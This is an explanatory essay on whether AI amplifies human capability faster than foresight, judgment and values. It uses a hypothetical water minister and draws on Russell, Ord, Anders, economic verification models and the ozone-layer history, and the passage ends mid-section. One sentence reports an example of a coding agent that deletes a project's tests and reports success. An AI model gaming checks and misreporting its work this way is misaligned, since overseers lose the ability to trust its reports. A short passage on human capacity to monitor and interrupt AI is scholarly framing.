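# The gap between AI-amplified capability and human judgment

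## What AI multiplies and what it may leave unchanged

Artificial intelligence lets a single person, company or government do more, faster and on a larger scale. According to the gap argument, this increase, or *amplification*, outpaces any improvement in users' foresight, judgment and values, and the mismatch raises the risk of catastrophe because errors that used to stay small no longer do. Versions of the argument are older than computers. The main opposing view is that people who become able to do more usually also come to understand the consequences of their actions better.

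In a hypothetical case, the water minister of a dry country has to choose between repairing the leaking pipes that supply the capital and building a canal to divert a river to it. Without AI, the canal might take fifteen years. In that time engineers survey routes, lawyers work through the land register, a treasury official finds an arithmetic mistake, and the government changes twice. With a fast, very capable and obedient AI system, the minister can open the canal in three years. The system compares two hundred routes in an afternoon, drafts the purchase orders and tenders, answers every objector's letter and keeps the contractors on schedule.

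Almost all of this help comes after the minister has chosen the canal. The AI has not changed what she wants from a water supply or whose complaints she takes seriously. She may have learned more from it about the consequences, but only if she asked about them, and a minister in a hurry asks about finishing by spring instead.

Her AI is close to real ones. As of December 2026, the strongest systems do long stretches of software and research work with little supervision, and an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly ninety years. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's products alone have more than a billion weekly users.

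Friar also reports that in August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of work by AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for every workday of human work, while people still set the priorities and judged the results. That figure measures effort, so the multiplier on useful output could be higher or lower. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closer to measuring output. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned participants to a weaker or a stronger Anthropic model and gave everyone eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. People with the stronger model needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of the weaker one, a speed-up of 1.8. The study was a pilot on one task with a goal set in advance, so it did not test how well participants choose goals.

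### Four things that can fail separately

*Instrumental capability* is the ability to bring about any chosen result. *Foresight* is the ability to predict an action's effects, including side effects. *Judgment* is the ability to weigh predictions, uncertainty and competing aims, and to choose well among the options. *Values* are what a decision-maker cares about, and how much. *Wisdom* is shorthand for foresight, judgment and values together.

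Suppose the minister picks a sound plan for good reasons, but the contractors pour bad concrete and the water never reaches the capital. This is a failure of instrumental capability, the kind AI most obviously fixes. Suppose instead that the canal works as designed, but the wells of forty villages downstream go dry because the river had been refilling the groundwater and nobody predicted what would happen without it. The minister's aims were decent and she chose well on the information she had, so the failure was one of foresight.

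Judgment can fail even when the forecast is right. A minister who cares about the villages might read that a canal has a one-in-five chance of drying up their wells and still open it at full flow, when a trial season at a tenth of the flow would have settled the question for little money. A minister with bad values can do the same harm without misjudging anything. She knows the wells will fail, weighs the costs competently by her own values, and builds the canal because the villages vote for the other party.

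The villages have the same dry wells whether the minister was ignorant, rash or callous. A later inquiry can learn little from the wells about which of these was the cause, though the remedy depends on it. A better forecast would have saved the villages from the ignorant minister, but it might not have slowed the rash one, and it would have given the callous one a more exact account of a harm she already accepted.

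Bertrand Russell drew a similar distinction between knowledge and wisdom in 1954, with nuclear weapons in mind. In *Knowledge and Wisdom*, he observes that his age surpassed all earlier ones in knowledge without a matching gain in wisdom, and asks what wisdom is. He puts a sense of proportion first, meaning the ability to notice everything that matters to a problem and give each part the weight it deserves. Specialisation makes this harder, since a researcher absorbed in the structure of the atom has no time to consider who will use the results. Russell thinks wisdom also needs an awareness of the ends of human life, and feelings as wide as the knowledge, because breadth alone is not enough. His example is Hegel, whose philosophy of history ran from the earliest times into an indefinite future but served mainly to glorify Germany. He describes the essence of wisdom as "emancipation, as far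 as possible, from the tyranny of the here and now", which means knowing about things remote in time or space and giving them due weight in feeling.

These elements do not correspond one to one with foresight, judgment and values. Proportion is mostly judgment and awareness of ends is mostly values, but freedom from the here and now involves both foresight and values, because the minister has to know that the villages depend on the river and care what happens to them. Russell also does not equate wisdom with caution. One of his examples is Abraham Lincoln, who conducted a great war. Russell concludes that every gain in knowledge and skill gives us more power to achieve our purposes, and so more capacity for evil if those purposes are unwise.

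Psychologists now put more weight on knowing one's own limits. *Navigating the Unknown*, a 2026 review by Grossmann and Weststrate, describes a field that has moved from portraits of rare wise people to the processes behind sound judgment under uncertainty. The review defines the central process, perspectival metacognition, as the capacity to recognise the limits of one's knowledge, coordinate different viewpoints, and track uncertainty and change. A minister who had it would notice that she had heard only from engineers. The "common wisdom model", a synthesis of many researchers' views that Grossmann helped to develop, pairs this capacity with moral aspirations, so its idea of wisdom, like Russell's, includes caring about the right things.

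### Where the distinction blurs

A tool can make predictions. If the minister's AI forecasts groundwater well, it has improved her foresight, or at least made better foresight available to her, just as it improved her engineering. How well AI predicts world events is an empirical question, but the definitions don't rule out large gains.

Three economists have tried to say what would remain for the human if prediction became cheap. Their everyday version, from Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction Machines*, is about umbrellas: the chance of rain does not tell you whether to carry one unless you know how much you like staying dry and how much you hate the carrying. A working paper of the same year, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), turns the point into a small model. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action that pays $S$ and a risky one that pays $R$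 if the state of the world is good and $r$ if it is bad, with $R > S > r$. The two states are equally likely, and $\tfrac{1}{2}(R + r) < S$, so without further information she plays safe. A prediction tool then reveals the true state with probability $e$, and her expected payoff becomes

$$e\left(\tfrac{1}{2}R + \tfrac{1}{2}S\right) + (1 - e)S,$$

which rises with $e$.

The minister can repair the pipes, which is worth 6, or build the canal, which is worth 10 if the rains hold and 0 if they fail. With no forecast, she repairs the pipes and gets 6. With a tool that reveals the coming rainfall four times in five, she builds the canal whenever the tool shows good rains, which happens 40 per cent of the time, and repairs the pipes otherwise. The forecast makes her bolder, which is justified on these numbers because her expected payoff rises to 7.6.

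The minister needs judgment because she does not know all the payoffs beforehand. For example, the canal may have a hidden cost, dry wells, that lowers its worth from 10 to 3 even in good rains. Without a forecast, she loses nothing by overlooking the wells, since she was going to repair the pipes anyway. Once a good forecast persuades her to build, the same oversight leaves her 3 worse off. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in general, better prediction raises the value of judgment that spots hidden costs and lowers the value of judgment that spots hidden opportunities. More then depends on an ability the tool did not improve, which is a good part of the gap argument. But in the model, where hidden gains are as likely as hidden costs, she is still better off on average, which is a good part of the reply. The payoffs are also her own, so if she does not care about the villages, better prediction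 will not make her count the dry wells as a cost.

The model has two limits. It defines prediction as statistical inference from known information to unknown, which, according to the paper, does not establish causes. A rainfall forecast is a prediction in this sense, but foresight also has to cover causal questions, such as what the canal will do to the wells. The model also assumes that only humans can determine the payoffs. That was reasonable in 2018, but in 2026 a minister can ask an AI model to weigh forty villages against a capital city and get a reasoned answer.

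The quality of such answers seems to lag behind other abilities, though the evidence comes from AI research and office work, not government. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest measurements in November. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in *MIT Technology Review*. But when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to show,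 as in most of a minister's decisions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two strongest on general benchmarks, met the research group Epoch AI's standard for employees on its own work tasks.

A more radical objection is that no line separates intelligence from wisdom. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, calls this the intelligence-completeness thesis. It holds that a sufficiently intelligent agent already looks far ahead, considers the people it affects and avoids irreversible loss, because neglecting these things would get in the way of its goals. Chang rejects the thesis. On his account, intelligence is the ability to optimise for a given goal, whereas wisdom involves asking whether anyone should pursue that goal at all, and more effort towards a fixed goal never raises that question. This argument is persuasive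 for a machine with a fixed objective, but less so for a minister, who may read the forecast about the wells and find that she cares about the consequences. Chang concedes that the boundary is not sharp, and that there are benchmarks for intelligence but so far only cases for wisdom.

### Growing at different speeds, and in whom

The gap argument can hold even if the boundary is blurred, because it is about relative rates of growth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) formalizes a closely related idea. It defines the gap as $G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$, where $C_{\text{AI}}(t)$ is the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time $t$ and $C_{\text{control}}(t)$ is the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt what those systems do. The gap widens whenever $C_{\text{AI}}$ grows faster than $C_{\text{control}}$.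 The paper adds that a widening gap does not establish catastrophe, since safeguards may have margin to spare, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

Both cautions apply to the minister. Her capability and her wisdom have no common unit, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Her wisdom has to be enough for the projects now within her reach, and a minister who can only dig ditches needs little. So the gap argument has to show both that her capability is growing faster than her wisdom and that using greater capability safely takes more wisdom than she has.

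Anyone making the gap argument also has to specify whose wisdom they mean. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) criticises the common remark that "the human-AI gap is widening" as incorrect on some metrics and difficult to prove as stated. That remark compares people with machines, whereas the gap argument compares a decision-maker's capability with her judgment, and AI may contribute to both.

With AI, the minister's decisions might improve for years while her own judgment, which she would show with the AI switched off, gets worse. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) discusses intelligence amplification, which the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart defined as increasing a person's capability to approach complex problems, and points out that amplification needs a human contribution to amplify. Handing routine calculation to a machine frees the minister's mind for harder thinking, but if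 she also hands over the weighing of options, she risks gradually losing the ability that made the help valuable.

A person and an AI working together do not always do better than either would alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites CriticGPT, an AI system that writes critiques of other AI output. It outperformed individual humans, but teams of a human and the AI did no better than the AI alone. Limited attention further reduces what the human contributes. In a model by Agrawal and colleagues, a person with formal authority over many decisions does best to concentrate on those where judgment matters most and let the machine make the rest, including some that she would have made better herself.

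What happens to the villages depends on the combined judgment of the minister and her AI. Her own judgment still matters because the AI does what she asks. This assumes that the AI has no aims of its own and doesn't take instructions too literally, as in Chang's example of a coding agent that is told to clean up a software project, deletes the project's tests and reports success. An AI that understands the minister and serves her faithfully will tell her about the wells if she asks, but whether it tells her without being asked depends on how its makers built it.

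According to the gap argument, AI that works as intended increases what decision-makers can do faster than it improves the foresight, judgment and values behind their decisions, by enough to make catastrophe more likely. On the hazard-knowledge view, the knowledge that makes a technology powerful also reveals its dangers and ways to reduce them, so people who can divert a river, for example, will generally understand rivers. On the incentives view, disasters come mostly from people who foresaw the harm and had reasons to go ahead, so better foresight would change little. Others think the balance between capability and judgment depends on design, and that developers can build AI that improves judgment before it multiplies power.

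The four positions part on six points:

- whether leverage, the factor by which a tool, loan or organisation multiplies the effect of one decision, turns ordinary errors into disasters;
- whether AI gives decision-makers better foresight;
- whether people who use AI judge better, both with it and after it is gone;
- whether greater ability improves values, so that a more capable minister would also come to care more about the villages;
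- what power does to the judgment of those who hold it;
- whether institutions, such as the courts and ministries that once took fifteen years over a canal, can adapt at the speed of AI.

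## The argument that power grows faster than wisdom

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the best-known recent version of this argument in *The Precipice* (2020). He argues that technology has made humanity powerful enough to destroy itself, while its wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all". His subject is existential risk, the risk of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable tyranny. He thinks this risk grows as the gap between power and wisdom widens, and that humanity will probably lose its future within the next few centuries unless it acts to protect itself.

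Stripped of any one author's vocabulary, the argument runs as follows:

1. Capability compounds, because each gain helps to produce the next.
2. Foresight, judgment and values grow slowly or not at all.
3. The harm from a bad decision grows with the capability of whoever makes it.
4. Some harms are permanent.
5. Therefore the risk of catastrophe rises until wisdom catches up.

The claim about permanent harm matters because people usually learn to handle a dangerous tool from accidents. The water minister can open her canal at a tenth of the flow, watch the wells and close the gates again. Humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe, so Ord thinks it has to manage existential risks by foresight rather than trial and error.

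In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves* (2020), Ord puts the existential risk at about 1 per cent for the last century and about one in six for this one. If the risk stayed at one in six, humanity's chance of lasting ten centuries would be $(5/6)^{10}$, or about 16 per cent, so the danger would be serious even if the gap stopped widening. The risk from natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes must be far smaller. Had it been even 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving the 2,000 centuries of human history would have been $0.99^{2000}$, about two in a billion. That calculation rests on a long record of survival, but the one-in-six figure is Ord's own estimate, and he says that nobody can give a precise one for a situation humanity has never faced.

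His main example is the Soviet submarine B-59. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship dropped low-explosive depth charges to force it to the surface. The crew had no radio contact, and temperatures on board ranged from 45 to 60 °C. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The political officer consented, which would have been enough on the group's three other submarines. But B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused and persuaded Savitsky to surface.

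Exhausted officers have always made misjudgments like Savitsky's, but his weapon could have started a nuclear war. Ord attributes the avoided launch to luck, since Arkhipov could as easily have been on another boat. A more hopeful reader might credit the rule that required several people's consent.

### What falls behind

Writers have made versions of this argument since the first atomic bombs, but they disagree about what lags behind power. The German philosopher Günther Anders thought it was imagination. His *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957) describes a growing gap between what people can make and what they can imagine. A person can repent one murder and perhaps imagine ten deaths, yet has no difficulty destroying a hundred thousand people. Horror restrains a killer who can see his victim but fails as the numbers grow, so Anders concludes: "The more boundless the deeds, the smaller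 the hindrance." His main book, published in 1956 and now available in English as *The Obsolescence of the Human*, calls this lag the "Promethean discrepancy". Pollman's *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders* explains that it also covers feeling and responsibility.

This failing differs from poor foresight. A war planner with accurate casualty tables has foreseen the deaths, but Anders would still say that the planner does not know what he is doing, and better forecasts would not change that. Anders considered politicians and generals as incompetent in this respect as everyone else, through no fault of their own. He asked all his readers to stretch their moral imagination deliberately and to have the courage to be afraid.

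Anders also doubted that wisdom could catch up with power permanently. Even if governments dismantled every bomb, the blueprints would remain and people could build more. Humanity would therefore have to decide every day, for ever, not to use the weapon. Hannah Arendt expressed a related fear in *The Human Condition* (1958). If know-how and thought had separated permanently, she wrote, people would need "artificial machines to do our thinking and speaking" and would become slaves of their own know-how.

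Catholic writers have argued that moral formation lags behind power. The theologian Romano Guardini wrote *The End of the Modern World* (1950) and *Power and Responsibility* (1951) in the wake of two world wars, according to *The Power of Humility in the Technocratic Age* in The Distributist Review. In a passage that the Catholic Education Resource Center quotes, he predicts that man will either convert his mastery over nature into good or "be at an end". Pope Francis brought Guardini's diagnosis to a much larger audience in *Laudato si'* (2015), an encyclical, or papal teaching letter, which repeats his judgment that "contemporary man has not been trained to use power well". Francis attributes this to human responsibility, values and conscience not having developed along with technology. He grants that societies have some mechanisms of control, but he calls them superficial and finds no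 ethics or culture able to teach self-restraint.

Francis complicates the argument by saying that technology gives those with the knowledge, and especially the money, dominance over everyone else. He also denies that technology is neutral, because it shapes how people live and what they think possible. On that view, capability may outrun values and, worse, change them, for example by leading a minister to see a river only as a supply of water. Neither man opposed technology as such. As Rajcani (2016) argues in *Technology and Ethics*, both regarded it as an ambiguous but essential part of human life, which people must measure against real values.

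Pope Leo XIV has since applied this line of thought to AI in his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on labour and capital, and the Holy See Press Office released it ten days later. Leo XIV describes the gap as an increase in means without growth in humanity.

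Ord, by contrast, says that humanity lacks "maturity, coordination and foresight", which are largely properties of groups. A world of individually wise people could still fail by this standard if they could not act together. Ord compares the species to an adolescent. If humanity's lifespan were scaled to a single human life, a four-year election cycle would last about four hours, and a politician who thinks three elections ahead would be planning for only half a day.

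In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also writes about institutions. He says humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and that it is deeply unclear whether its "social, political, and technological systems" are mature enough to use it. He compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who think ten times as fast as everyone else. He says a national security adviser would worry about the country's own aims, about terrorists or dictators who might use it, and about the economic and social upheaval it could cause even if it were peaceful.

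The gap argument concerns AI that does what its users want, so it does not cover the worry about the country's own aims. The other worries fit it well. Amodei is less sure than Ord that wisdom has fallen behind, and he thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. His position gives him a close view of the pace of AI and a commercial interest in how the public sees it.

Versions of the argument differ in which ability they say is lacking, so they call for different remedies. An AI system that forecast events very well would supply some of the foresight that Ord finds missing, but it wouldn't make anyone feel the predicted deaths more strongly. A treaty might solve a coordination problem without improving anyone's conscience. Evidence that one of these abilities is improving therefore counts against only some versions of the argument.

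### Whether harming is easier than helping

Greater capability lets people do more good as well as more harm. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2013), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu defend the claim that causing great harm is much easier than conferring an equal benefit. Without this asymmetry, amplification might look worthwhile if most people meant well. Persson and Savulescu use the claim to argue for moral bioenhancement, meaning genetic or other biological methods of making people behave better.

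Their everyday example is a car. Most of their readers could kill several people on any given day by driving into a crowd, but few ever have the opportunity to save as many, because rescuers need a threat that already exists and that they can remove.

They trace this to the way complex things work. A person stays alive only while many conditions hold, and removing any one of them is enough to kill her. The same applies to mistakes. The villages' farming depends on the river behaving roughly as it always has, so a careless change to its course is much more likely to dry up a well than to improve one.

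John Harris, a bioethicist, found the claim "totally implausible" and offered counterexamples, including a Mr Schuringa, who saved many people at once by foiling a terrorist attack. Persson and Savulescu reply that they never denied such rescues happen, only that they happen often. They raise a harder case themselves, that people in rich countries could each save hundreds of lives by giving money to good charities. They answer that this depends on two unusual circumstances, great global inequality and aid agencies that other people have already built. They argue that a fair comparison would include equally efficient agencies for killing, and would remove the laws and safety measures that restrain pilots, doctors and chefs, who have many lives in their hands.

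Harris also argued that a permanent preventive measure, such as a vaccine against smallpox, could save at least as many lives as the disease had taken. Persson and Savulescu accept that the benefit was enormous but stress how hard it was to achieve. Smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, and ending it took a vaccine followed by a ten-year World Health Organization campaign in every country. Spreading the disease takes far less knowledge, as English colonists showed when they distributed infected blankets. Protection against smallpox would still leave people vulnerable to other weapons.

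Harris has the stronger argument about the size of the benefit. If the 300 million deaths fell before the campaign ended in 1977, smallpox was killing about four million people a year, so by a crude estimate each further decade without it saves about forty million lives. Given enough time, eradication will prevent more deaths than smallpox caused in the last century. Persson and Savulescu are still right that harm is quicker, needs less cooperation and can be done by more people, and the gap argument depends on this. Eradication also lasts only as long as nobody releases the virus again.

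A further step in their reasoning is weaker. They maintain that even if saving a life were as easy as taking one, the rescuer would do less good than the killer does harm, because the rescue is only one of countless conditions for the victim's future. But they also define benefiting someone as making her better off than she would have been without the act. By that definition, someone who saves a drowning swimmer benefits her by every good year she goes on to have, and a murderer would have taken those same years from her. The many conditions of life make killing easier than saving, but they don't make the good of a rescue smaller than the harm of a murder.

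The case Persson and Savulescu call Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever, does not depend on this step. Harris objects that if a madman can destroy the world with a doomsday machine, someone else can save it just as quickly by killing him. Persson and Savulescu answer that one act can end the human future, but no single rescue can guarantee it, because another madman or an asteroid may come tomorrow. Harris himself says that nobody can ensure safety, and they take this as conceding the point.

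Harris's remark that incompetence is as dangerous as wickedness helps the gap argument, because if stupid or negligent people can also cause a disaster, the argument does not need to assume that many people are wicked. Persson and Savulescu agree with the remark, and explain that they focused on wickedness because they were arguing for moral enhancement. Harris believed that cognitive enhancement would equip people to deal with such dangers, while Persson and Savulescu want to pursue cognitive and moral enhancement together.

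The asymmetry concerns opportunity, and it does not show that greater capability will do more harm than good. Almost nobody drives into a crowd, although millions of people could. Law, habit and ordinary decency limit the danger. The worry is that these restraints may be less effective when the same number of careless or malicious people can each do far more damage.

### The economic version

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes a version of this argument by comparing two costs. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as broadly capable as a person.) The cost of automating a task, $c_A$, falls exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result, $c_H$, cannot fall in the same way, because a human checker has limited hours, needs experience to know what to look for, and may have to wait for the consequences.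 The measurability gap, $\Delta m$, is the distance between what AI agents can carry out and what people can afford to verify, and in the model it widens as computing power increases.

As AI makes drafting cheaper, skipping the human check saves a larger share of the total cost. In a hypothetical example, a ministry pays 100 for an AI system to draft a groundwater plan and 20 for an engineer to check it. The price of the draft halves every year, falling to about 3 after five years, while the check still costs 20. Skipping the check would cut the ministry's bill by a sixth in the first year and by 86 per cent after five years.

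The two costs divide work into four regions, which the minister's project can illustrate:

| Region | Automating | Checking | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial zone | Cheap | Affordable | Purchase orders for concrete |
| Runaway risk zone | Cheap | Unaffordable | A plan whose effect on the wells will take thirty years to show |
| Human artisan zone | Hard | Affordable | Mending a leaking pipe by hand |
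| Pure tacit zone | Hard | Unaffordable | Winning the villages' trust |

The danger lies in the runaway risk zone, where using unverified AI is rational for each firm because it keeps the savings while everyone shares the risk. Catalini and colleagues call this cost to others a "Trojan Horse" externality. Hidden debt builds up from output that scores well on whatever people measure but departs from what they intended.

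The paper also predicts that the supply of good checkers will shrink. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, so automating that work leaves fewer people who can later become experts. Existing experts also record what they know in data that trains their replacements. Having one AI system check another creates false confidence if the systems share blind spots. The paper argues that societies can avoid these outcomes if they expand verification along with AI, for instance through better monitoring tools, simulated practice for trainees, and liability rules that make firms pay for the harm they cause.

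This version of the argument has two advantages over the older ones. It is based on a measurable scarce resource, hours of competent checking, and it explains the risk without assuming that people are foolish or cruel. It also resembles the incentives view, because the firms in the model know they are not checking.

Its main result, however, depends on the shapes the model assumes for the two costs. If a computer can check an answer reliably, human time is no longer the limit, and METR's account of recent progress suggests that AI is improving fastest on these tasks. The model is most convincing about decisions with slow or disputed results, like the canal. Checking also wouldn't stop a callous minister, because her canal would pass every inspection.

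### Which premises could fail

Four of the argument's five steps are factual claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. The claim that capability compounds has the most support, at least for AI itself. Amodei points to a decade in which systems improved predictably as developers added computing power and training, and says that AI now writes much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next generation. He also says that progress may be slower than he expects, and that even very powerful AI may be limited by how long physical processes take. The minister's AI can compare two hundred routes in an afternoon, but her concrete takes as long to set as before. What a decision-maker can do may therefore grow more slowly than the ability of her tools.

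The claim that wisdom grows slowly is much less secure. Ord's verdict is a broad judgment about history, and Anders's rests on reflection about what people can feel. Persson and Savulescu offer a possible explanation, drawing on evolutionary biology and psychology. They hypothesize that human moral psychology evolved in small societies with simple tools, where people could affect only their immediate surroundings and the near future. But their hypothesis concerns individuals, and their own examples of pilots and doctors show that institutions can restrain people whose instincts have not changed. The hazard-knowledge view denies outright that wisdom grows slowly, and AI designed to improve judgment could make the claim false.

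Harm may not grow in step with capability, because the ability to detect and repair damage can grow too. A ministry that builds canals faster does more damage if the route is wrong, but with better sensors and pumps it may also notice the damage sooner and repair more of it. The asymmetry between harming and helping is some reason to expect repair to fall behind, but it doesn't show by how much.

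It is an open question how many of the errors that AI amplifies could lead to permanent harm such as extinction, but most could not. If the canal dries up the wells, the minister can close the gates and send water tankers while the ground recovers. Unless ordinary errors can plausibly lead to permanent ones, the argument supports only a prediction of larger accidents, which is a serious claim but a weaker one than Ord's.

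Even if all four claims are true, the conclusion does not necessarily follow, because the total risk also depends on how often people make dangerous mistakes. It could fall if mistakes became rarer faster than they became more harmful. This is why the physicist Max Tegmark describes the situation as a race between wisdom and the power of technology. A society could try to win the race by slowing the growth of capability or by speeding up the growth of wisdom. Francis asks people to slow down, though he adds that nobody proposes a return to the Stone Age. Ord thinks humanity needs technology to fulfil its potential and asks for more care in governing it. Persson and Savulescu oppose pausing science because they expect it to provide the means of moral enhancement too.

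## The argument that capability brings knowledge of its own hazards

People who hold the hazard-knowledge view answer that people learn what can go wrong as they gain a capability. They add that people learn more by using a technology, and that the wealth it creates pays for precautions.

The physicist David Deutsch states the view in its most general form in *The Principle of Optimism*, a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that all evils come from insufficient knowledge and that no law of nature prevents progress. When people try to improve things and fail, he writes, it is because they "did not know enough, in time". He offers this as an explanation of failure and does not promise success.

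Deutsch also cares more about repair than prevention. In a talk in Oxford, Deutsch (2005) said that problems are inevitable but soluble. He argued that people can only take precautions against dangers they know about, so a society also needs a general ability to put things right, just as medicine treats injuries rather than teaching people to avoid punches. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, an interview with Horgan, he ranks geoengineering first among responses to climate change, protecting people from the effects second and cutting carbon emissions third, an order few climate scientists would accept.

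The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky reached a similar position by studying regulation. His *Searching for Safety* (1988) distinguishes anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them, from resilience, which means learning from errors how to recover in better shape. He thinks resilience is usually better. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous* summarises his idea that a free society lets very many people make small ventures into the unknown. When some of these end badly, everyone else learns where the hazards are. A regulator who demands proof of safety before any trial prevents those errors, but also stops people from learning from them.

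According to a 1988 review from the Cato Institute, Wildavsky also argued that the risky parts of economic activity are hard to separate from the parts that increase wealth. A regulator who removes the risk often removes the wealth too, and Wildavsky believed that wealth saves lives. In *Richer is Safer*, Wildavsky (1980) observed that in the century after 1870 almost every rise in wealth came with a rise in safety from accident and disease. A version for financial analysts (Wildavsky, 1981) adds British figures showing that people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age. Sick people also earn less, however, so wealth may explain only part of the pattern. The evidence also concerns people who die one at a time rather than in large disasters.

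The psychologist Steven Pinker brought these ideas to a wide readership in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He borrows Deutsch's claim that problems are soluble and supports it with long-run statistics. On American roads, for example, deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from about 24 in 1921 to about one in 2014. He expects people to handle the dangers of AI as engineers handle those of cars, by testing systems before giving them control. He makes a separate claim that reasoning improves morals.

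### Three ways to learn about a danger

The hazard-knowledge view relies on three mechanisms, and the water minister's canal can illustrate each.

The science behind a technology also predicts its harms. To design the canal, engineers need to know how much river water flows on, how much evaporates and how much soaks into the ground. The same equations, solved for the land downstream, give the level of the water in the villages' wells. Once the engineers have a model of the river, forecasting the harm takes little extra work. But this works only if someone solves the equations for the villages and the science that the engineers used covers the harm.

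Using a capability produces data on how it fails. Suppose the minister opens the canal at a tenth of the flow and the water level in the wells falls twice as far as the model predicted. Her engineers correct the model, and the designers of the next canal start from the corrected version. Roads became safer in this way. Learning from use works best when failures are frequent, small and easy to trace to a cause.

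Wealth makes people more willing and able to guard against danger. A family that can barely feed itself will accept a dangerous water supply, but once it is comfortable it cares less about an extra meal and more about living longer. A rich ministry can also afford spare pumps, water tankers and hydrologists with time to spare. Wildavsky valued this surplus because it helps against dangers that nobody has predicted.

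### The ozone layer

All three mechanisms worked for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), though slowly. The engineer Thomas Midgley developed them as refrigerants in 1928. They replaced gases that could poison or burn people, so as far as anyone knew then, they made refrigerators safer. Manufacturers later also used them in spray cans and foam.

In 1957 the British chemist James Lovelock invented the electron capture detector, which can detect certain gases at a few parts per trillion. He took one on a voyage to Antarctica in 1971 and 1972 and found a CFC in the air all along the route. His 1973 paper on the measurements said that the compounds posed no conceivable hazard.

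The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked where the gas would go. Their paper of June 1974 predicted that CFCs, which almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks down, would last 40 to 150 years and build up to between 10 and 30 times their existing concentration. They would drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms, and each atom would then attack the ozone that shields life from that light:

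$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2, \qquad \text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2.$$

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland worked this out eleven years before anyone reported a large loss of ozone. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978.

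In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. Their instrument had measured ozone there since the 1950s. A NASA satellite had recorded the loss too, but the processing software had flagged the lowest readings as probable errors. Nobody had predicted the hole. Molina and Rowland had expected gradual thinning, and Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed only a year later that ice clouds over the pole speed up the reactions that destroy ozone.

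Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still settling the cause of the ozone hole. The treaty committed them to halving CFC production by the end of the century. They tightened it as the evidence and the substitutes improved, and rich countries ended almost all production by 1996. In a 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. A NASA team led by Paul Newman simulated a world without the treaty and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065.

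The CFC case strongly supports the claim that people can discover a hazard by theory and act on it before most of the harm occurs. The warning came from the growth of science as a whole, 46 years after CFCs were invented. Neither Midgley nor the firms that sold CFCs learned about the stratosphere by making refrigerators. Lovelock built his detector for other purposes, and Molina and Rowland worked at a university.

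Research on nuclear weapons had similar side benefits. Scientists who tracked radioactive fallout from bomb tests learned how air circulates around the planet, and the computers that weapons laboratories helped develop ran early weather and climate models. Evidence of fallout in food and in children's teeth added to the pressure for the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. Twenty years later, researchers used atmospheric models to argue that smoke from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter".

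### A model in which growth buys safety

The wealth mechanism has a mathematical version. The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, ask whether faster technological progress makes an existential catastrophe more likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with the *hazard rate* $\delta_t$, the probability of such a catastrophe per unit of time. The chance that humanity never suffers one is

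$$S_\infty = e^{-\int_0^\infty \delta_t\,dt},$$

so what matters is the total area under the hazard curve. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, the area is infinite and catastrophe is certain sooner or later.

Suppose first that the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Humanity has to pass through every level, and the risk at each one is the hazard multiplied by the time spent there. Doubling the speed of progress halves that time and therefore the risk. Stopping at a dangerous level is the worst choice, because the hazard continues indefinitely.

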